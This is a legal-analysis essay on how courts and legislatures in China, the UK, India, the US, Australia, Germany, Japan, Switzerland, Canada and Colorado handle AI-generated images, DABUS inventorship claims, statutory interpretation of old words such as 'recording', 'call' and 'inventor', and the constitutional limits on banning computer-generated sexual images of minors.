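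In February 2023 a man named Li used Stable Diffusion to make a photograph-like portrait of a young woman. He posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu under the title "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze", labelled as an AI illustration. A blogger named Liu used the picture, without its watermark, to illustrate a poem. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan. Lin (2025), in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, calls the resulting judgment the first in China on copyright and authorship in AI-generated images.

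In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court applied a statutory definition under which a work must be an original "intellectual achievement" in literature, art or science that has some form of expression. The judges decided parts of this from the picture itself, which looked no different from an ordinary photograph or painting and so belonged to the field of art. For originality and intellectual achievement, they used a causal test that examined what Li had done.

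He had chosen a model and an add-on file, and written prompts for the subject ("Japan idol"), the light ("golden hour") and the look of the film. He had also entered a long list of things to avoid, nearly all of it copied from an online forum. After seeing the first picture, he reduced the weight of the add-on. He then changed by one the random seed, the number from which the software builds its starting noise. Finally, he added words such as "shy" and "cool pose", and published the fourth picture. The court concluded that he had made aesthetic choices and refined the result, although the model had in effect drawn every line.

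The weakest step in this reasoning is a demonstration in the courtroom. Li changed some prompts and settings and got different pictures, which the court took as a sign of personal expression. This proves that the inputs affect the output, but not that Li could foresee how, and nobody can predict what changing a random seed by one will do. His descriptions of the pose and the light are much better evidence of personal expression.

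The judges then compared Li to a client who commissions a painting. The painter is the author in that case, because the painter has a will and makes his or her own choices. They reasoned that a model has no will, so Li had no rival for authorship. The US Copyright Office also compares prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist, but it concludes that the client is not the author, and that nobody is when the artist is a machine. The American conclusion follows more directly from the comparison, because a client does not become the author just because nobody else qualifies. The Chinese court needed its separate finding about Li's choices, which it supported with an openly purposive argument that copyright exists to encourage people to create with the latest tools.

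Under the Chinese statute an author must be a natural person or an organisation, so the model could not qualify. The court held that the model's designers did not qualify either, because they had made a tool without intending any particular picture and their licence disclaimed rights in the output. Li won an apology and 500 yuan.

Chinese courts have since ruled both ways. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another successful claim, in which two businesses had to pay compensation for using an image that the claimant had generated and then changed with editing software. But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused copyright in generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer could not show an original creative process behind them. The Beijing court that decided Li's case ruled in the same year that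 claimants need records from the time of creation, and that re-enacting the process afterwards, as Li had done, is not enough. These decisions leave the principle of Li's case intact but make it much harder for casual users to benefit from it.

### The person who made the arrangements

British law assigns an author to computer-generated works, which the 1988 copyright statute defines as works with no human author. For computer-generated texts, plays, music and art, section 9(3) treats as the author whoever undertook the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts 50 years from the work's creation. Lord Young, the minister responsible, told Parliament that this was the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. The government wanted people to invest in AI with confidence, and it also had weather maps and statistical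 data in mind.

The UK government thinks the person who made the arrangements will usually be whoever typed the prompt. That is plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, but one of the few decisions on the section points towards the developer. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), about a pool video game, Mr Justice Kitchin held that the author of the images on screen was the person who had devised the game and written its program. The player had contributed no artistic skill. A court could regard somebody who types only Anna's name into an image generator as more like the player than the government assumes.

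Section 9(3) is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that works be original. An original work must now be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect the author's personal touch, but the section applies only when there is no human author. The contradiction emerged after 1988, as courts adopted the European test of originality in place of an older British one that required mainly skill and labour. The government doubts that a court would hold the section wholly ineffective, because Parliament clearly intended it to have some effect, but the government cannot say what an original work without a human author would be.

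In March 2026 the government proposed removing copyright protection for works that a machine generates alone, such as text and images, unless evidence of the protection's value emerges. It had found little sign that anyone used the protection, and 78% of the online respondents who answered its questions on the subject did not want to keep it. OpenAI told the consultation that it claimed no copyright in generated outputs. Works that people make with help from AI would keep ordinary copyright. The section remains in force for now.

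In Britain, copyright in a sound recording goes to its producer and does not depend on human creativity, so a recording of birdsong is protected. The government believes that an AI-generated recording qualifies in the same way. The audio file of an AI-generated song would then be protected, but not its melody or lyrics. That view also treats a file that never captured a performance as a "recording".

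India has a clause like the British one, and Thaler tested it with the same picture he had used in the United States. The Indian statute defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". According to Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, the Copyright Office ruled in August 2026 that this person was Thaler. He had argued that his system, now named DABUS, had worked without a text prompt or any human intervention at the time. The registrar replied that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work", and that Thaler had designed the system, chosen how to train it and supplied the photographs, thesaurus entries and sentences it learned from.

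The registrar thus accepted that the picture was original and that Thaler was its author, but rejected the application because Thaler would not unconditionally replace the machine's name with his own. The Delhi High Court agreed on 26 November 2026 to hear an appeal and listed it for March 2027 (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*). The results in India and the United States differ because India's Parliament wrote a clause for computer-generated works and Congress did not. The registrar's reasoning might also have helped Thaler in the United States if he had not abandoned his claim to be the author himself.

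### One set of inventions, seven rulings

Thaler also named DABUS as the inventor in his patent applications for a flashing light that attracts attention in an emergency and a food container with an unusual surface. He claimed the patents as the machine's owner. South Africa, which does not examine the substance of patent applications, granted one in 2021. Patent offices elsewhere refused, and he went to court.

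American law left Thaler the least room to argue that a machine could be an inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being, as the Supreme Court had decided about another statute. The Patent Act's oath requirement also refers to the inventor as "himself or herself", not "itself". The judges found the text unambiguous, so they did not consider Thaler's policy arguments.

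Australia's statute leaves "inventor" undefined, and in 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court ruled in Thaler's favour. He observed that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", which can refer to a person or a thing. He also reasoned that a broader meaning would serve the statute's declared aim of promoting technological innovation. He found that Thaler could derive title to the patent from the machine because Thaler owned and controlled the machine.

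Five judges reversed the decision in April 2022. They began with the section listing who may receive a patent, namely the inventor or somebody whose right ultimately comes from the inventor. They thought every entry on that list assumed an inventor with legal personality, because otherwise there would be no rights to pass on. They also thought Beach had let a view about good policy decide a question about the statute's words and structure. The dishwasher example shows the gap in his reasoning, because a machine can wash dishes without anyone needing to acquire a right from it.

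The UK's Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the deviser must be a natural person. Lord Kitchin, who had decided the video game case as a trial judge, gave the judgment. Thaler had argued that he owned what his machine, DABUS, produced, much as a farmer owns a cow's calf. Kitchin answered that this principle concerns physical property and that no rule of law extended it to inventions. He stressed that the court was not deciding whether inventions by AI ought to be patentable, and that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

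Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that only a human being can be an inventor, but it let Thaler name himself as inventor with a note that he had caused the AI to generate the invention. The court reasoned that a person whose contribution significantly influenced the result may count as the inventor, and that no system was known to search for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court reached a similar outcome in June 2025. It refused to register DABUS as inventor but accepted Thaler, because he had taken part in the process and had recognised an invention in the output.

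Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected Stephen Thaler's application in January 2025. It found that the patent statute creates rights only for inventions by natural persons, and it left the legislature to decide whether AI inventions deserve protection.

| Court | Main ground | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, trial judge, 2021 | The noun and the Act's aim | DABUS accepted |
| Australia, appeal, 2022 | Who may be entitled to a patent | DABUS refused |
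| United States, 2022 | The word "individual" | DABUS refused |
| UK, 2023 | "Deviser" and entitlement together | DABUS refused |
| Germany, 2024 | The inventor as a holder of rights | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted |
| Japan, 2025 | Entitlement, with change left to the legislature | DABUS refused |
| Switzerland, 2025 | The inventor as a human being | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted |

Six of the seven courts refused to accept the machine as an inventor, although their statutes had different wording. Most of them reasoned that a patent starts as somebody's right and a machine cannot hold one, however the invention came about. Deference to the legislature mattered less than it may seem, because judges generally turned to it after they had read the statute, to explain why they would not consider policy.

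The results differ much more on whether Thaler himself could have been the inventor, which the American and British courts did not have to decide. According to Mayer Brown, revised guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office in November 2025 confirmed that inventors may use AI tools, but neither the agencies nor the courts have drawn a clear line on how much a human must contribute.

### An algorithm found without human input

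Recent results are harder to dismiss than Thaler's, whose critics could doubt that his machine worked as independently as he claimed. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found, with no human input, the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous problem about whether a logical formula can be true.

Copyright would not protect the algorithm, whoever found it, because it covers only the way an idea is expressed. It can protect the text of a paper explaining the algorithm, and any parts that people wrote have human authors. If a model had written the whole paper, the paper would have no author in the United States. In India and, while section 9(3) remains in force, the UK, the author would probably be Anthropic, since a company can make the arrangements for a work or cause it to be created. Under the reasoning in *Li v. Liu*, someone would have to show that they made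 choices about the wording, and just asking the model to solve the problem would hardly be enough.

A patent is also unlikely for a piece of pure mathematics. If the model had instead found a new battery material in the same way, the inventor under American law would be whoever conceived it, meaning whoever first had a definite and complete idea of it in mind. The researchers would have learned of the material by reading the model's answer, and someone who learns of an invention from a colleague is not its inventor. The material would therefore probably have no inventor and could not have a valid American patent, unless somebody's choice of problem or method contributed significantly to the answer.

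A German court might accept the people who prepared and directed the system, although "no human input" would challenge the court's assumption that such a system always depends on human influence. The Swiss court's approach looks the most generous, since somebody at the company recognised what the model had found. But recognition is a strange basis for calling a person an inventor, because it would reward whoever read the output first, and a company could have a second program do the reading.

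Patent offices seldom question the inventor named on a form, and Thaler had to litigate only because he named his AI system, which he believed was the inventor. A company could instead name its lead researcher and receive a patent. The challenge would come later, if the company sued a competitor for infringement and the competitor asked to see its logs of the model's use. Those logs would show when the idea first appeared and whether a person or the model wrote it down.

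## Do textualist and purposive judges reach different results?

Ten rulings on old words do not fit well with lawyers' usual expectation that a judge who looks to a statute's purpose will stretch an old word to cover new technology and that a textualist will refuse.

| Court | Word | Method the judges professed | Type of case | Did the word cover the new thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 2003 | "embryo" | Purpose | Civil | Yes |
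| Ontario Court of Appeal, 2021 | "visual recording" | Text and purpose | Criminal | Yes |
| Australia, trial judge, 2021 | "inventor" | Ordinary meaning and the Act's aim | Civil | Yes |
| Colorado Supreme Court, 2025 | "digitally reproduced" | Legislature's intent and purpose | Criminal | No |
| Nova Scotia, 2026 | "visual recording" | Text, context and purpose | Criminal | No |
| Ninth Circuit, 2026 | "call" | Ordinary meaning, checked against purpose | Civil | Yes |
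| Texas judge, 2026 | "telephone call" | Ordinary meaning at enactment | Civil | Yes |
| Seventh Circuit, 2026 | "telephone call" | Ordinary meaning at enactment | Civil | No |
| D.C. Circuit, 2025 | "author" | Text and structure | Civil | No |
| Australia, appeal, 2022 | "inventor" | Text and structure | Civil | No |

The first five courts gave real weight to purpose, and three of them extended the word. The other five worked mainly from the text, and two of them extended it. That difference is small, and even a larger one would not be conclusive in a sample of ten hand-picked rulings. Disagreements between courts using the same method are more informative. The Seventh Circuit and the Texas judge both looked for the 1991 meaning but gave opposite answers about text messages. In Colorado, the trial court and the Supreme Court both tried to give effect to the legislature's intent, but only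 the trial court thought the legislature had meant to cover the images.

Courts have also reached the same result by a different method. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit accepted that a text message was a "call" by deferring to the FCC's reasonable interpretation. The US Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024, but in *Howard*, the case about the Ivanka Trump video, the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion without it. The judges then split over the word "using", and each side argued that both text and purpose supported its reading. The majority said that its narrow reading matched the Act's aim of protecting people's seclusion. Judge Rawlinson, dissenting, quoted a Supreme Court warning that judges must not try to improve a statute and an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling that courts should construe this Act in line with its protective purpose.

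### How a search for purpose can end in a narrow reading

In the Halifax case, the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia applied the modern principle and added a three-part test from a textbook by the Canadian scholar Ruth Sullivan. Under that test, an interpretation should be plausible (it complies with the text), promote the legislature's intent, and be acceptable (the outcome is reasonable and just and respects accepted legal norms).

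Judge Duffy did not work through the three parts, but they explain the result well. The prosecution's reading was strong on intent, since the offence existed to protect people from sexual humiliation online, and at least arguable on the text. It failed on acceptability because the judge thought it would deny the accused fair notice and take over Parliament's role. A judge can therefore follow Canada's purposive method faithfully and still acquit, because the method itself includes reasons for restraint.

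Colorado's judges reached a narrow reading by different reasoning. In *People of the State of Colorado, In the Interest of S.G.H* (2025), they wrote that a court's "fundamental responsibility" is to give effect to the legislature's intent and purpose. They took intent to mean roughly what the legislators of 1998 had in mind, and one of their three reasons was that nobody then could have envisioned image generators. That reason is the weakest, because hardly any new technology would fall under an old statute if the legislators had to have envisioned it. Even a textualist such as Justice Gorsuch accepts that "money" in a 1937 tax law covers wages sent by electronic transfer. The other two reasons, about copying and the choice of "reproduced" over "produced", are much better.

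Stating the purpose more generally, as protecting children from sexual exploitation, would have favoured the prosecution, as it did in the trial court. The D.C. Circuit likewise described copyright's purpose as encouraging the production of works rather than giving authors a special reward. Someone who had paid to build an image generator could argue that this purpose supports protecting its images, but the judges left that argument to Congress. The Beijing court relied on a similar purpose when it ruled for the man who had written the prompts.

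### Better predictors than method

The kind of word in the statute predicts the result better than the judge's philosophy does. In the nude-image cases, courts mostly asked how a picture was made when the word named a process, as "recording" and "reproduced" do, and looked at the picture itself when the word named only a result, as *afbeelding* does. The House of Lords' embryo case is the exception, because the definition mentioned a process, fertilisation, and the judges did not require it. Courts start from the statute's wording, but a strong enough purpose can still lead them away from it.

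Whether a case is criminal predicts the result less reliably than it seems to. Only one of the three criminal rulings in the table extended the word, but English judges in a 1996 criminal case treated computer data as copies of photographs, and the Amsterdam court convicted. Strict construction of criminal statutes matters most when the other arguments are close, as they were in Halifax. Judge Duffy wrote there that much unacceptable behaviour is not criminal and that Parliament must set the limits. A civil claim over a nudified photograph under Alberta's statute, which uses the same noun, would be a good test. If the claimant won, that would suggest the Halifax acquittal depended more on criminal law than on the noun.

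Judge Duffy also relied on the scale of the change, reasoning that interpretation is for moderate, incremental developments and that generative AI was "monumental". This seems to be the wrong test, because a technology's social importance does not determine how far its products are from the meaning of a word. Photo editors could put one person's head on another's body long before 2014, and the ministers' working group had altered images in mind in 2013, yet Justice Puddington acquitted the Ontario husband over that kind of picture. Cloning was not a modest development, and the Lords extended the 1990 Act to it.

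Courts show restraint more often when there is a pending or recent bill. Congressional committees were waiting for the Supreme Court's ruling on piano rolls, Colorado had already amended its statute, and Canada's Parliament was considering Bill C-16 when the Halifax accused went on trial. A judge who expects reform soon may find it easier to leave a gap in the law. But the bill may not explain the restraint, since a narrow ruling gives legislators a reason to act, and public alarm can produce both a prosecution and a bill. In the embryo case, the Lords extended the old Act even though Parliament had already passed an emergency statute on cloning.

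### The argument from later amendment

In Halifax the bill also served as evidence of what the existing law meant. Judge Duffy asked why Parliament would amend the *Criminal Code* if the *Code* already covered AI-generated images. The prosecutor conceded that Bill C-16 did not help his case, but replied that Parliament may strengthen or clarify a provision that a court can already apply.

His reply had legal support that Judge Duffy did not mention. Under the rule headed "Amendment does not imply change in law" in Canada's *Interpretation Act* (1985), an amendment does not count as a declaration that the earlier law was different. The next subsection extends this to any declaration about the previous state of the law. These rules probably do not forbid a judge to read the debates on a bill, but they do remove the inference that the judge's question invited, since a bill that Parliament has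 not yet passed can hardly prove more about the earlier law than an Act.

Legislators often amend statutes to remove doubt. If law professors disagree about whether an offence covers deepfakes, a careful government will put the answer in the statute even if it thinks prosecutors would probably win.

A later statute is also weak evidence of what an earlier legislature meant. Before the Supreme Court of Canada decided *United States v Dynar* (1997), a money-laundering case, Parliament had widened the offence from "knowing" that property came from crime to "knowing or believing" it. The judges reasoned that a later statute shows at most how the present Parliament interprets its predecessor's work, and that interpretation is for the courts.

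The other Canadian bills were even weaker evidence. Judge Duffy was satisfied that Parliament had identified a need to criminalise deepfakes, and cited three bills, none of which had passed at that point. One had lapsed, and another was a single MP's proposal with no date for its second reading. The lapsed bill, on online harms, expressly covered convincing fakes in its own definition of intimate content but would have left the definition in the *Criminal Code* unchanged. The government may have thought the offence too narrow but chosen to deal only with platforms for the moment, or it may have thought the offence needed no change.

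Bill C-16 made different kinds of changes. According to the Government of Canada's summary, the amended offence includes realistic depictions of a person as "nearly nude", a category that the old definition did not contain. Adding that category clearly changed the law, but it does not follow that the part about nude deepfakes did too.

The bill is better evidence that the section's meaning was uncertain when the judge had to decide than of what Parliament meant in 2014. It showed that people who had studied the section closely doubted whether it covered deepfakes. Disagreement among lawyers does not prove that a text is ambiguous, but it makes ambiguity more plausible, which helps the accused under strict construction.

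Colorado courts start from the opposite presumption, that an amendment changes the law unless somebody shows that the legislature's sole intent was to clear up an ambiguity. They consider the amendment's history and wording, and whether the old provision was ambiguous. The history strongly suggested change. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor, spoke of closing a "technological loophole" and catching up with 37 other states. Even the state public defender's office, which opposed the bill, agreed that updating the statute made sense. But these statements show what people thought in 2025, and the court had to interpret words from 1979 and 1998.

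The opinion is also inconsistent about ambiguity. In paragraph 34 the judges say that "reproduced" has several possible meanings and turn to legislative history, which Colorado courts do only when a statute is ambiguous. In paragraph 50 they say that they know of no ambiguity that the 2025 amendment could have been clarifying. In footnote 9 they try to reconcile the two passages by explaining that the legislature added a new paragraph to deal with generative AI and did not set out to clarify "reproduced".

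That explains what legislators were trying to do in 2025, but the third step of the test is whether the old provision was ambiguous, and the judges had already treated it as ambiguous. This mistake probably did not affect the result, because the amendment's history and wording both suggested that it changed the law. A finding of ambiguity might even have given the boy a second argument, based on strict construction.

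Under the Colorado presumption, if a legislature promptly amends a doubtful statute, everyone already charged under the old wording gains an argument for dismissal. Canada's rule avoids this problem, but it leads courts to disregard some amendments that do reveal a gap in the old wording.

### Dunn's plain reading and Diab's purposive one

Suzie Dunn of Dalhousie University concluded in 2024 that, on a plain reading, the Canadian offence covered only "authentic images of a person". Robert Diab of Thompson Rivers University took the opposite view in a January 2025 essay, "Are sexual deepfakes not a crime in Canada?" In the passage Judge Duffy quotes, however, Diab accepts Dunn's plain reading, that the images must on their face be of the person themselves. The two disagree about whether a criminal court must stop at the plain reading.

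Diab relies on *R v Paré* (1987), a murder case in the Supreme Court of Canada. Murder was first-degree if the killer caused the death "while committing" an indecent assault. Paré had assaulted a young boy, waited about two minutes and then killed him to stop him from telling his mother. His lawyers argued that the assault was over by then. The court held that the phrase covered a killing that was part of one continuous sequence of events, because any line drawn at the end of the assault would be arbitrary. Diab concludes that judges may depart from strict construction when a narrow reading produces arbitrary results or defeats the provision's aim.

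Diab finds both in the intimate-image offence. For example, a man who doctors a nude picture of his partner before posting it could raise the easy defence that the ministers' working group had feared. He also asks why the offence should cover a grainy but genuine photograph but not a doctored one that convinces everybody.

The first example is strong, but a camera did capture the nudity in it, so a court could convict the man without calling an invented body a recording. The second example depends on what the offence protects. If it protects privacy, the distinction between the grainy photograph and the fake is not arbitrary, because only the photograph reveals something true about the person's body. If it protects dignity and control over one's sexual image, the distinction is much harder to defend, since both pictures can do the same damage. Parliament's concern with cyberbullying suggests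 that the offence protects dignity, but the definition's two conditions about expectations of privacy suggest that it protects privacy.

The reading in *Paré* was also closer to ordinary usage. In ordinary speech, "while committing" a crime can easily include the moments just after it, when the criminal is still dealing with the victim. People do not ordinarily use "recording" for a picture of something that never happened. Dunn's argument is therefore stronger on the Halifax facts, and Diab's is stronger for a real nude photograph that somebody has retouched.

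### The general case for each approach

Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, argued for restraint in a 1983 article, *Statutes' Domains*. He reasoned that legislators bargain and pursue an aim only as far as the votes allow, so a judge who extends a statute to serve its apparent purpose may give one side something it failed to win. Easterbrook would treat a case that the legislature did not address as outside the statute, unless the statute clearly gives courts the power to develop the law.

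In *Reading Law* (2012), Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner let judges use purpose only to choose among "various textually permissible meanings", in a passage that the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Howard*. They also wanted general words to have general coverage, which would let an old word reach things that nobody had anticipated. This approach is more expansive than Easterbrook's, so textualists can disagree with one another about new technology.

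The best reason to prefer textualism is that it makes a judge's choice easier to check. Anyone can look up how people used "recording" in 2014, but it is harder to check a claim about how far Parliament would have wanted to go. The weakness is that judges must also choose between dictionary definitions, as the courts that disagreed over "call" did.

The law professor William Eskridge argued in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (1987) that judges should also consider how society and the law have changed since enactment. In his view, the text matters most when it is clear and recent. When it does not settle the question and circumstances have changed in ways the legislature did not expect, current circumstances should count for more. Legislatures cannot revisit every statute, and a court that refuses to extend one is not being neutral, because the law's protection then shrinks as technology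 changes.

The argument is strongest for an old statute that nobody is likely to amend. It was weaker for the Canadian offence, which was only about eleven years old when Judge Duffy ruled. The offence's text also favoured a reading limited to genuine images, and Parliament was already working on an amendment.

Scalia and Garner are closer to an ordinary purposive judge than the labels suggest. Both choose among the meanings that the words can bear, and both may consult purpose in doing so. They differ mainly in how many meanings they accept. A judge who thinks "recording" can mean any lifelike image will ask which meaning serves the Act, while one who thinks it cannot will never reach purpose. Most of the disagreement therefore arises when judges decide what the words can mean, before they apply either method, which is probably why a judge's professed method predicts so little about the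 result.

### What restraint costs, and what extension costs

The man in the Halifax case sent out his images between November 2023 and February 2024. According to Justice Canada, Bill C-16 became law on 18 June 2026, and most of its reforms took effect a month later. The reformed offence generally doesn't cover someone who shared a deepfake of an adult before the reforms took effect, because new crimes do not apply to past conduct. The five women in the Halifax case still got some result, because the accused had pleaded guilty to two other charges. The three girls in Colorado fared worse, because the court ordered the dismissal of every charge before it.

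Marck lists harms that victims of such images can suffer, including post-traumatic stress, job loss and, in some cases, suicide. The research she cites dates from 2017 and concerned "revenge porn", so it is better evidence about genuine images than about generated ones. Her recent examples from Calgary and Edmonton involve school pupils, but the gap in the criminal law mainly affected adults, because Canada's separate offence on sexual images of children probably already protected the pupils.

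Judicial restraint can also make a problem hard for legislators to ignore. In remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, Canada's justice minister said that courts rarely point out a need for legislation so clearly, and that the courts recognised they could not rewrite offences themselves.

Extending an older word to cover AI-generated material has different drawbacks. The judge has to set limits that a legislature would have debated, such as how convincing the picture must be, whether a visible label matters, and how much editing turns a recording into a fake. The Amsterdam court had to invent its own threshold, and another court might choose a different one. The new reading also applies to the accused in that case, who acted before anybody had announced it.

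Legislatures can correct an overly narrow reading of a criminal statute more easily than an overly broad one. Victims of sexual deepfakes have public sympathy, and Parliament acted within months of the Halifax ruling, although the bill was already under way. People convicted on an over-broad reading have little support in any legislature, and an amendment might come too late for those who have already served their sentences. This is a good reason for criminal courts to favor narrow readings, though a weaker one in countries where reform is unlikely.

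Extending an old statutory word can catch people unprepared even in civil cases, where no one faces prison. The majority in *Howard* warned that the dissent's reading would make it presumptively unlawful to text anyone a video file without prior express consent. At $500 for each unlawful message, a campaign that sent 10,000 could face a $5 million claim.

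## What happens when a statute drops the link to reality?

A legislature can avoid disputes over whether something is a "recording" by banning any material that looks real. The US Congress tried this for sexual images of children in 1996, two years after Britain's Parliament added the "pseudo-photograph" to its law. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2002, largely because it covered images made without harming a child. The link to reality that Congress had removed from the statute therefore still mattered under the First Amendment.

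### Images that "appear to be" of minors

Until 1996 the federal ban on child pornography covered only images made using actual minors. The Child Pornography Prevention Act extended it to any visual depiction that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Under this wording, only the image's appearance mattered. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002, text on FindLaw) that the prohibition "does not depend at all on how the image is produced".

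Kennedy contrasted the 1996 Act with the rule from *New York v. Ferber* (1982), under which states may ban sexual images of real children even if the images are not obscene. That rule had two main justifications. The images are a permanent record of a child's abuse, so people who pass them on injure the child again, and the trade in them gives people a motive to commit the abuse. Neither applies if no child took part. The Act, Kennedy wrote, covered speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Sobel later drew much the same distinction between records and depictions. In Kennedy's opinion, it determined whether Congress could punish people for an image at all.

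The Court also objected to the breadth of the Act's wording. Read literally, the Act covered a Renaissance painting of a scene from mythology and a film in which adult actors played teenagers having sex. It is therefore less clear how the ruling would apply to a ban limited to generated images that pass for photographs. Justice O'Connor, joined on this point by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia, would have upheld the ban on images created wholly by computer.

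The government had also argued that leaving such images legal could cause harm. Abusers might show them to children to win their cooperation, and the images might encourage offenders and sustain the market for real ones. Kennedy answered that Congress could punish those who misuse the material without banning it, and that a tendency to encourage crime was too remote a connection to justify a ban. He also thought that realistic substitutes would drive real images off the market, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if they could sell a computer image instead. That assumes buyers don't care whether an image is real, which he did not establish.

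Finally, the government argued that experts might soon be unable to tell real images from computer-made ones, which would let guilty people escape conviction. Kennedy replied that banning lawful speech to catch unlawful speech "turns the First Amendment upside down". He also found it insufficient that some defendants could avoid conviction by proving that only adults appeared in the images. That defence did not cover possession or computer-made images, and a person who had not made an image might be unable to show who was in it, or whether that person existed.

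Justice Thomas agreed with the majority's result but took the problem of proof more seriously. The government could not name any defendant whom a jury had acquitted because the images might be computer-generated. He thought Congress should be free to pass a narrower law if technology ever made it impossible to prove that a child was real.

### Obscenity in place of a real child

In 2003, Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which added section 1466A to the federal criminal code. The section covers "a visual depiction of any kind" that is obscene and shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It expressly removes the need to prove "that the minor depicted actually exist", as quoted by the National Association of Attorneys General.

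Congress openly dropped the link to reality and relied on obscenity instead. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury can apply that test without knowing how the picture was made.

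Other provisions still depend on how an image looks or whom it shows. According to *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (Jason, 2025), federal law also bans images that are indistinguishable from traditional ones and images of identifiable minors, while some states ban only images that involve the physical abuse of a child.

Obscenity law gives the government less power than the law on images of real children. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state could not punish a man just for having obscene films at home, because it had "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", what he may read or watch. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend that protection to sexual images of real children, because the state was trying to protect the victims, not control the owner's mind.

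### The possession charge against Steven Anderegg

Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin accuse Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, of using Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children. They say he also sent such images to a minor on Instagram and explained how he had made them. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages in October 2023. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under sixteen.

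The trial judge dismissed only the fourth count, possession, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026). Judge Lee assumed the allegations were true and asked whether the government could punish Anderegg for having such images at home.

The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's images, unlike the films in that case, were connected with interstate commerce, because he had downloaded the software and his computer had crossed state lines. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government then argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults. Lee replied that the ruling had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

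The government conceded that the pictures did not show an actual child and could not be linked to one, so it could not rely on *Osborne* and needed another reason as strong as the protection of victims. It offered reasons that Kennedy had rejected in *Ashcroft*, and the judges found that its argument about grooming was the same one it had made in its 2001 brief. *Ashcroft* had left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such images and abuse, but the government supplied none, and the research the judges looked up themselves was inconclusive.

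| Image | May the government ban sharing it? | May it ban having it at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the abuse of a real child | Yes | Yes |
| Shows no real child, not obscene | No | No |
| Shows no real child, obscene | Yes | Not in the Seventh Circuit |

The *Anderegg* ruling covers only possession at home of images that show no real child, and the production, distribution and transfer charges remain. At the hearing, the government had conceded that for the possession count it would rely only on what Anderegg had in his house. NAAG describes a January 2026 case, *United States v. Yener*, in which a court followed the trial judge's reasoning in *Anderegg* but refused to dismiss a similar charge. Investigators had found the generated images on devices outside the defendant's home, and the court declined to treat a phone as equivalent to a house.

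The ruling may also protect home users of image generators less than it seems to. The owner of the films in *Stanley* could possess them without having produced them, but a person who generates an image on a laptop does both at almost the same moment. The trial judge had declined to extend *Stanley* to production, and the Seventh Circuit did not have to consider that question. Someone who makes an obscene image alone at home and shows it to nobody could therefore still face the production charge.

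In a concurrence joined by Judge Kolar, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance "if an appropriate case should arise". They thought the day Thomas had foreseen might have come. NAAG reports that the US centre that collects tips about child exploitation received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 by 2025. The rise shows the burden on investigators but is a poor measure of how many images people generated, because the reports include attempts to upload known material to AI services.

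The concurring judges also raised an argument the government had not made. Citing Sobel, they noted that researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If people want such material for training, demand for generated images could increase demand for real ones. The Court decided *Osborne* on that kind of concern. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* had likewise identified the training data as a possible ground for criminalising generated images, along with the presence of an identifiable child.

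This argument would restore a link to reality through the model. It is strongest against a person who collects abuse images to train a model or an add-on file. The experts in the *Getty* case agreed that each training image affects the weights only slightly, so the argument is much weaker against someone who types a prompt into a general-purpose generator. The judges said the record contained too little information to evaluate the point.

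### When the person shown is real

The images in *Anderegg* showed no real person. The picture generated from Anna's name also records no event, but it shows a real woman, and the Take It Down Act applies only to images of real people. *Ashcroft* does not settle whether showing a real person is enough to justify a ban. The 1996 Act had a separate clause on "morphed" images, made by altering innocent pictures of real children. Nobody challenged that clause, and Kennedy remarked only that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the ones in *Ferber*.

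Sobel thinks that courts have upheld bans on invented images by pretending that the images are factual records, and that deepfake laws will make this harder. These laws use factual terms such as "digital forgery" and "indistinguishable", but they typically cover images that reasonable viewers can easily tell from real recordings. Noti-Victor notes in a Jotwell review that a person can generally avoid liability for defamation by making clear that a story is invented, but that under most deepfake laws a label saying "fake" is no defence. Sobel concludes that the laws ban certain pictures because they are outrageous, not because they make false statements, and American courts are suspicious of such bans.

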